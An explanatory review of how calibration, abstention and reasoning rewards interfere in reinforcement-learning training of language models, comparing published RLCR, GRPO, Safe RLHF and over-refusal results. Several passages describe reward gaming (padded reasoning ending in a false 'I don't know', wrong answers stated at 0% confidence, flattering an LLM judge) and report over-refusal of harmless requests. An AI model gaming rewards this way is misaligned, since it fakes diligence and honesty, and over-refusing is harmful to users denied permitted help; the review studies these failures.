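# Interference between calibration, humility and deliberation rewards in language model training

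## What do calibration, humility and deliberation rewards pay for?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. After training the model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a question with a known answer, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Developers can add rewards for how the model handles its own uncertainty. A calibration reward is for stating confidence that matches how often the model is right. A humility reward is for abstaining, hedging or deferring when the model is likely to be wrong, and a deliberation reward is for the reasoning that comes before the answer.

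These rewards can interfere with each other. A model rewarded for admitting ignorance may start to decline questions it could have answered. This may happen because the goals conflict, in which case developers have to choose how much of each they want. Or the goals may be compatible and the fault may lie in how the rewards measure them or in the training algorithm, in which case a better reward or algorithm could recover the lost performance.

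### Why these three traits belong together

Accounts of wisdom treat all three as parts of good judgement. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, February 2026) divides wisdom into two layers. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, supply candidate answers to a problem. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones, by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules and checking whether the result is plausible. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. She shows intellectual humility, in the article's sense, by recognising what she does not know.

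In the preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues tabulate several psychological theories of wisdom, in which calibration, humility and deliberation recur in some form. For example, one theory includes managing uncertainty, while another includes reflective thinking and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. Johnson and colleagues also predict in the preprint that the benefits of wise metacognition, such as robustness and safety, will amplify one another.

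That is a reason to want the traits together, but it isn't evidence that a training run can produce them together. Calibration also fits awkwardly with the other traits. Johnson and colleagues describe tests of calibrated confidence as much more tractable than tests of the wider skills, but also narrower, because they mostly use well-defined laboratory tasks.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on a reward that a program computes by checking the answer. Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

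1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. The checker gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

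Suppose a model is asked what year a telegraph cable first carried a message across the Atlantic. The right answer is 1858, and the tempting wrong answer is 1866, when a lasting cable came into service. The model writes four responses: one right, two wrong and one abstention. Under the plain reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a ternary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

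| Response | Plain reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1858" | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "1866" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "1866" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under the plain reward, training discourages the abstention as strongly as the wrong year. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mainly criticise RLVR for favouring guessing, since a guess has some chance of earning 1 and an abstention has none. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to match the higher confidence, and overconfidence grew.

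Two features of the advantage formula matter once there is more than one reward. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasoning that led to it. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If four answers are all right and one gets an extra 0.02 for being longer, that answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only right answer in the table, although the bonus is a fiftieth of the reward for being correct. Damani and colleagues left out the division in their own runs because they thought this might help with examples of extreme miscalibration.

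### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers, but a reward has to score answers one at a time. A proper scoring rule can still reward calibration because it scores each stated confidence against the outcome, and its expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

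Calibration rewards usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the model is right 80% of the time, its average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming either 100% or 60% confidence would raise the average to 0.20.

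Squaring the difference is what makes this work. With the plain difference in place of the square, the same model would average 0.32 by honestly stating 80% and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so it would do best to exaggerate. For the Brier score a little algebra covers the general case. A model that states confidence q in an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

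The first term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero when q = p. The second term depends on which answer the model chose, not on the confidence it stated, and is zero if that answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration more directly, over a whole test set. The evaluator sorts answers into bins of similar confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten) and calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, and gives ten at 50% and gets five right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

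A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify its errors. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 60% every time has an ECE of zero. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that always states 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. A model with the same accuracy that states 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one has the maximum AUROC of 1, but its ECE is about 0.39.

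In practice, too, one way of measuring confidence can have a better AUROC than another but a worse ECE. Damani and colleagues took one RLVR-trained model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and extracted confidence from them in different ways. Accuracy was 63.0% throughout, since the answers were the same. The average probability of the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state gave a much better ECE, 0.10, but a much worse AUROC, 0.55. Ranking answers for human review needs a good AUROC, while deciding whether a 90% claim is safe to act on needs good calibration.

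Higher accuracy can also make a model look better calibrated. If a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15, although it has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. To guard against this, Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, the error in their GRPO run rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

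### The proxies, and how a response can satisfy them

A proxy is the measurable quantity that developers reward in place of the trait they want. For calibration, it is usually a proper scoring rule applied to the model's stated confidence. The best-known version is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. At 80% confidence, a correct answer therefore scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

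The usual proxy for humility is a higher reward for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, as in the ternary reward. Deliberation is harder to reward because careful thought can't be checked against an answer key. Developers instead use a length bonus, a model trained to score individual reasoning steps, or another language model that rates the reasoning as a whole.

Suppose that the model would answer the telegraph cable question with 1858 in ninety out of a hundred responses. In one of the others, it announces five times that it will double-check, recalls nothing about any cable, fills three paragraphs and concludes that it doesn't know. The length bonus and the abstention reward both favor this response. A judge might well approve too, since Shen and colleagues list verbosity and flattery among the ways a model can exploit a language-model judge. But the response is neither careful nor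 humble, because none of the reasoning bears on the question and the model disclaims knowledge that it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy*, believing that one is not wise is not, by itself, an important sign of wisdom. The same is true of saying "I don't know".

A scoring rule can be gamed in a different way. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model that gives a wrong answer, such as "1492", with 0% confidence gets a perfect score, because 0% is the right confidence for a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may do this, which is one reason RLCR also rewards correctness.

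The scoring rule also ignores the prose around the number. A response could say that the cable "undoubtedly" opened in 1858 and then give a confidence of 60%, and the rule would score only the 60%. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that calibration should be separated from humility because Brier scores reward accurate probabilities and not honest expression of them. This objection is strongest when the probability stays inside the model and weaker when the user can read it, though a user who sees "undoubtedly" next to 60% still has to decide which to believe.

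Even the correctness reward is a proxy. Damani and colleagues count a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference string, so a right answer that is worded differently may get no correctness reward.

### What counts as interference

Interference is a loss on one objective caused by adding another. To measure it, we compare the model with one trained without the added reward, not with the model before training. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% under a combined reward but would have risen to 65% under the original reward alone, the added reward lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The loss may change with the weighting of the rewards. The best achievable combinations of performance on the objectives form a Pareto front.

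Ideally the two runs differ only in the reward and use the same starting model, questions, amount of training and prompt. The prompt is easy to overlook, and it may differ because a calibration reward requires the model to state its confidence and a plain correctness reward does not. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model learned to write its reasoning and an answer, while the RLCR model was given a longer prompt and learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level as well. Any difference between the two models could come from the reward or from the extra writing.

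They partly addressed this by testing the RLVR model with the prompt that asks for an uncertainty analysis. Its responses on HotpotQA grew from 92 tokens to 224, its ECE improved slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, and its accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.3%. The prompt alone therefore lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, nearly as much as the 0.9-point gap between the RLVR and RLCR models in the main comparison. Neither difference means much on a test of 1,000 questions, where the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. The check also changed the prompt only at test time, after the models had trained with different prompts. A cleaner experiment would train both models to write the analysis and the confidence level, but reward only one of them for the quality of its confidence level.

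## What did the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness show?

Developers faced a similar conflict in 2022, when they trained chat assistants to be both helpful and harmless. They wanted the assistants to do what users asked but refuse to assist with crimes or produce abuse. An assistant could avoid harm by declining every request, but it would then be useless. Much of the conflict came from how developers collected and scored their data, but some remained after they improved the scoring.

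### Two datasets that pulled apart

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained models using human preferences. People compared pairs of responses, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and its score became the reward. The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one over the other. If one response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that a person would choose it is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

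Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness dataset, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red teaming) and chose the more harmful response, which was then treated as the worse one. The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant.

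Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training preference models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. A preference model trained on only one kind of data got far fewer than 50% of comparisons right on the other kind, which is worse than guessing, so it usually picked the response that people had rejected.

The red-teaming data exaggerates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. For most red-teaming prompts, the more obliging response is the worse one, so a preference model trained only on these prompts can't learn that most requests are innocent. Preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data learned to favor helpful answers in ordinary conversations and polite refusals when requests were harmful.

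The conflict was also smaller in larger models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the trade-off came from failing to tell the two apart. Large preference models also learned to judge summaries without getting worse at judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so combining objectives does not always reduce performance.

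### Why evasive answers won

Early versions of the assistants trained on these rewards gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. On a red-teaming prompt, "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score, and a model only has to recognize the type of request to say it, while being helpful takes much more skill.

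The data collection method made this worse. Workers chose the more harmful response at every turn, so the conversations steadily deteriorated, and after the first turn the data had no examples of good replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the imbalance but didn't supply the missing examples.

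### Rewarding refusals that explain themselves

Many of the same researchers then tried to remove the evasiveness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, blamed it on the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the human labels for harm with a model's own judgements, guided by 16 written principles:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, criticizes its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
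2. The new model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a second model picks the less harmful response in each pair according to a principle.
3. A preference model learns from these choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and its score becomes the reward.

The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". In crowdworkers' comparisons, it was also less harmful than the earlier assistants at a given level of helpfulness.

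Part of that advantage came from a change in the test. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The older type of assistant was trained on comparisons made under the previous instructions, so the new test penalized it for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, even though a separate measure of absolute harmfulness showed it becoming less harmful. The experiment also changed the source of the labels and the behavior they favored. Without a run on human labels collected under the new instructions, it's hard to know how much of the improvement required using a model as the judge.

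Too much training on the new reward made the assistant harsh towards users or prone to stock reassurances, such as telling someone who had asked about racial superiority that they were valued. Repeatedly rewriting the answers to red-teaming prompts also raised their harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores.

In one variant, the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing between responses. This deliberation harmed its calibration, usually pushing the probability it gave each option close to 0 or 1. As a result, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

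### Separate labels for separate goals

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each response safe or unsafe. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A likely reason is that workers weighed the two goals differently. Some of the apparent conflict in a single label may therefore be disagreement about how much each goal matters.

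A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings and a cost model learned the safety data. Training then increased the reward while adjusting the penalty for harm to keep the average cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating it about 89% and 80% of the time.

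Alpaca-7B was weak on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it could improve on both before it reached the Pareto front, even if the two still conflicted. Dai and colleagues' comparison with simpler training, which used seven fixed weights on the cost, is more informative. The extreme weights improved one trait at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved both, but by less than *Safe RLHF* did. At least part of the loss under fixed weights was therefore avoidable, although GPT-4, not people, judged this comparison.

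The cost model was itself an imperfect proxy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a model trained on comparisons must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost, and gives examples of safe responses that the original cost model scored as unsafe. The objection is too strong in general, because Dai and colleagues also trained on safe and unsafe labels, which should lead the model to score both responses as safe. But even with these labels, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified only about 86% of responses correctly. When the cost model marks a harmless response as unsafe, training makes the language model less helpful without making it safer.

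### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In an example from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a model refuses a harmless translation request. *OR-Bench* (2024) made the problem measurable on a large scale, with 80,000 prompts that a model should answer, including a harder subset of 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to detect models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

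Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, with another language model as the judge:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that drew unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
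| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama and complied with fewer harmful ones, so a model can be as safe as Llama without refusing as much. Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than any other model in the table and still produced unsafe content for more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability. That is a little strong, since with so few models the data fit any true correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41. Judges also disagreed much more about harmful compliance than about over-refusal.

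A trade-off can still exist within each model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening patterns of internal activity that lead a model to refuse made it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the model began to refuse nearly everything.

The two results are consistent if refusal depends on both a threshold and the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces either refusals of harmless requests or answers to harmful ones, but increases the other. Improving the model's ability to tell the requests apart can reduce both errors. For stated confidence, AUROC measures the similar ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

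Refusal rates also don't measure everything that matters to users. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests whether rewording a request without changing its meaning makes a model refuse a request it had answered. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model becomes helpful again once the user explains that the purpose is benign.

### Scoring the output instead of the decision to refuse

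*OR-Bench* ends by remarking that refusal is "a false binary", because a response can be useful without including the harmful part. OpenAI built its 2025 training method on this idea. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but the model's training had focused on the user's apparent intent.

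Safe-completion training scores the response itself for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. Suppose a fully detailed but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0 and s = 1, and a general overview without the dangerous details has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The products are 0, 0 and 0.6, so the overview earns the highest reward. Adding the scores would still rank the overview first, at 1.6, but the dangerous answer and the bare refusal would each earn 1 instead of 0.

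Because the reward is a product, a completely unhelpful refusal scores no higher than a dangerous answer. To reward good refusals, OpenAI also counts indirect helpfulness, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in safety method, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, judging safety by their own standards instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. For the production models, which differ in many other ways, reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses and 85% of o3's as safe, and they found GPT-5 more helpful in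 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

The controlled experiment is good evidence that refusal training had reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. In automated grading on a four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for benign and ambiguous ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, while a refusal with concrete alternatives can get a 3. Much of the improvement therefore came from better refusals rather than from giving users what they asked for more often. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behavior, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

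*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction by keeping the model's decision to refuse but steering the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%. These rates don't show whether the models refused less often.

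Better scoring can't remove the conflict when an honest user and a dangerous one send the same request. A licensed fireworks technician may need the exact figures that GPT-5 withholds. GPT-5 offers safety standards and a checklist for suppliers, which is better than a bare refusal but not what the technician asked for. Unless the model can learn more about who is asking, it has to give the figures to both users or to neither.

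### Does the comparison carry over?

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness applies best to abstention, because "I don't know" replaces an answer just as a refusal does. Declining a question that the model could have answered corresponds to over-refusal, and giving a wrong answer corresponds to complying with a harmful request. A higher reward for abstaining can make the model abstain more often without improving its ability to recognize its own errors. Stated confidence is different because the user still gets an answer. For example, a model asked for a date can answer "1858" and add that it is 60% sure.

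Preference rewards also treated admissions of ignorance inconsistently. Evasion scored well in the harmlessness data, but Bai and colleagues found three test cases where their preference model confidently and wrongly favored the less evasive response. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a detailed answer containing errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. People had written that answer to be misleading, so it may not be typical of what a model would produce.

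Calibration has a firmer standard than helpfulness or harmlessness. If the answer key is right, the Brier score has a fixed target, such as the year the cable first carried a message, and instructions to raters can't change it. Such instructions did affect harmlessness ratings, since telling crowdworkers to penalize evasion changed which assistant counted as more harmless. Rewards for deliberation usually lack a fixed target, so they are more exposed than calibration rewards to the problems Anthropic had with its raters.

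Abstention falls in between. A developer can ask the model the same question many times, count the right answers and work out whether declining was reasonable. Whether a refusal was reasonable often depends on what the user intends, which more samples can't reveal. Even for abstention, someone still has to decide how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it, and that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The questions a model should abstain on also change as it learns, while a dangerous request usually stays dangerous.

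The closest counterpart to a safe completion is an answer that states the model's uncertainty, or one that covers only the part the model knows. The ternary reward gives no credit for doing either, so "1858, but I'm only 60% sure" gets the same reward as "1858".

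## How much accuracy does a calibration reward cost?

Published measurements of the change in accuracy range from a slight gain to a loss of more than seven percentage points. Damani and colleagues, who developed RLCR, found almost no loss, while Ma and colleagues, who proposed an alternative to it, found a substantial one. The teams used different models and tests, and the measured loss also depends on what the baseline model has to write.

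### The original experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. In each case, they compared a model rewarded only for correctness (RLVR) with one trained by RLCR.

| Training questions | Test | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
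| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Math | Three math datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.2 points on the kinds of questions the models had trained on, both well within the margin of error. On unfamiliar datasets, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and lowered it by 1.6 points after training on math. With this many test questions, the average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets has a standard error of at most 0.7 points in each case. These two differences are therefore a little too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but they point in opposite directions, and a second training run might change either of them. Calibration improved a lot in every row.

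The HotpotQA training data may have made calibration unusually easy to learn. In two thirds of the training questions, the researchers had deleted one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model could often notice that evidence was missing. A hard math problem gives no such clear sign, which may be why ECE fell to 0.03 on HotpotQA but only to 0.10 on math.

The one large drop in accuracy came from an extra training step. After training on math, the RLCR model wrote generic analyses of its own uncertainty that rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution. To improve these analyses, Damani and colleagues added a supervised warm-up, in which the model first learned to imitate 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. With the warm-up, accuracy on math was 72.2% and calibration was the best of any method they tried. But accuracy on the five other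 datasets fell to 43.8%, 7.1 points lower than RLCR without the warm-up and 4.0 points lower than the original model. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, where training on a narrow set of examples erases other abilities. The reward was the same with and without the warm-up, so the calibration reward doesn't explain this drop.

A second model can also improve calibration without changing the answers, which leaves accuracy the same. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, and used its predictions as the confidence. ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on math, close to RLCR. This method requires training and running two large models. It also did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.33 compared with 0.25 after training on math.

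Calibrated confidence can raise accuracy when a model answers each question several times. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence beat a simple majority vote on average across seven datasets. A developer with enough compute for the extra samples might recover a small loss in accuracy this way.

### A larger loss on harder problems

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, and tested it on five sets of math problems. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems of mixed difficulty. AMC23 and AMC24 come from the American Mathematics Competitions. AIME24 and AIME25 come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with 30 problems a year.

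The paper reports two accuracies for GRPO with a correctness reward. In one setup, the prompt asked the model only to solve the problem, and the confidence came from its token probabilities. In the other, the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence.

| Test | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, answer and confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
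| AMC24 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Ma and colleagues emphasize AIME24, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO with stated confidence scored 40.0%. They found a similar loss in programming on LiveCodeBench v5, where accuracy was 32.0% for GRPO and 26.7% for RLCR, so the RLCR model solved about a sixth fewer problems. But its ECE was lower, at 0.231 compared with 0.393 for GRPO. On HumanEval+, an easier coding test, RLCR's accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than GRPO's.

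RLCR's average accuracy on math is 0.9 points lower than that of GRPO with stated confidence, and 3.9 points lower than that of GRPO without it. RLCR beat GRPO with stated confidence on MATH-500 and both AMC sets, but lost to it on both AIME sets. The average gives each test equal weight, so the 60 AIME problems make up two fifths of it and the 500 problems in MATH-500 make up one fifth.

On MATH-500, one of the three math datasets that Damani and colleagues also used, Ma's RLCR model scored only 0.2 points below GRPO without stated confidence, the same gap as in Damani's math average. So for these two Qwen models, the teams' results mostly agree on moderately difficult math, and the large losses are on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

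### Choosing the right baseline

Neither GRPO column is an ideal comparison for RLCR. Ma and colleagues trained GRPO on the original problems, but trained RLCR with prompts that also asked for a confidence level. The 57.4% therefore seems to come from a model that was given this request only at test time. The same request lowered the untrained model's average from 49.0% to 46.4%, so an unfamiliar instruction alone can reduce accuracy. Because RLCR was trained with the request, the 0.9-point drop seems to understate how much the calibration reward reduces accuracy.

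The 3.9-point figure could be too high if stating a confidence level makes answers worse even after training. But Ma and colleagues' own method also trains with the confidence prompt, and it averaged 60.8%. A model can evidently learn to state its confidence without losing accuracy, so the calibration reward probably lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy by closer to four points than to one.

Ma and colleagues also compared GRPO with CCGSPG, another calibration method, which adjusts training according to the model's token probabilities and doesn't require the model to state a number. They trained both on the same prompts, so this comparison avoids the prompt problem. CCGSPG scored lower on all five tests, averaging 57.6% against GRPO's 60.4%. Because CCGSPG changes the training objective and not just the reward, this result doesn't show how much accuracy RLCR loses. But it suggests that adding calibration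 can reduce accuracy even when the prompts match.

Damani and colleagues asked their RLVR model for its confidence only after it had finished its answer under its usual prompt, so the request could not affect the answer. Their baseline therefore corresponds to GRPO without stated confidence. Compared with this kind of baseline, the calibration reward lowers accuracy by 0.9 and 0.2 points in their experiments and by 3.9 points in Ma's. Matching the baselines thus widens the disagreement between the two sets of results.

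### How much could be noise?

Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues reduced the noise by running each small test four times, which gives 120 answers per model on AIME24. (A score of 32.8% isn't a whole number of correct answers out of 120, so some detail of the scoring must differ from their description.) If every problem were equally hard, the standard error of the gap between 40.0% and 32.8% would be about 6 points. The actual error is smaller because some problems are nearly always solved or nearly always missed, and both models answered the same problems. Still, the 7.2-point gap is only suggestive. Repeating the test also can't show whether the gap would hold on different problems or after a second training run.

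The results from other models are more convincing. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and with Qwen3-14B. RLCR scored below GRPO on all five tests for both models:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average | 8.3% | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 54.1% | 64.3% | 59.8% |

The best single piece of evidence that the calibration reward reduced accuracy is Llama's score on MATH-500, which was 36.3% with GRPO and 28.8% with RLCR. With 500 problems, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The results table doesn't give the prompt for the GRPO models, but if it included an unfamiliar request for confidence, that would have lowered their scores and made RLCR look better. RLCR still improved both models' average accuracy over the starting point, so the calibration reward reduced the gains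 from training but did not eliminate them.

Difficulty explains part of the pattern. MATH-500 is hard for Llama, which lost a lot of accuracy on it, and moderately hard for Qwen3-8B, which lost almost none. Qwen3-14B fits this explanation less well, because it lost 2.4 points on MATH-500 despite solving 95% of the problems with GRPO.

The training methods also differed. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question, while Ma and colleagues sampled 8, which gives a noisier estimate of each response's advantage. Damani's team did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ma's formula for GRPO includes this division, and they mention no exception for RLCR. Damani's team started from a base model, and Ma's from an instruction-tuned one. Neither team varied these choices one at a time. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than a rival's, and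 RLCR was the method Damani's team introduced.

### Accuracy can peak and then fall

The cost may also depend on when training stops. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR for 1,000 steps on a large set of math problems. On AIME, accuracy peaked around step 400 and then declined, while the Brier score generally kept improving.

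The average RLCR reward can rise while accuracy falls, because it equals accuracy minus the average Brier score. If accuracy falls from 30% to 28% while the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.15, the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.13. A developer watching only the reward would see an improvement.

Arora and colleagues used the calibration reward on MATH-500 to choose which version of the RLCR model to test. They chose the one from step 800, long after accuracy on AIME had peaked. They suggest that the later drop in accuracy may partly explain why RLCR did worse than their own method, which rewards abstention. Stopping earlier might have preserved some accuracy but left the model less well calibrated.

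It isn't certain that the calibration reward caused the decline. On the same model and problems, the abstention method generally kept gaining accuracy, so the model had not reached its limit. But that method also uses a different update rule. A run with RLCR's update rule and a plain correctness reward would show whether accuracy falls after step 400 anyway. Long training can't fully explain the losses that Ma and colleagues measured, since they tested their models after about 120 steps.

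Calibration training went wrong in another way when Arora and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same problems. The model only ever stated a confidence of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The four-billion-parameter model didn't do this.

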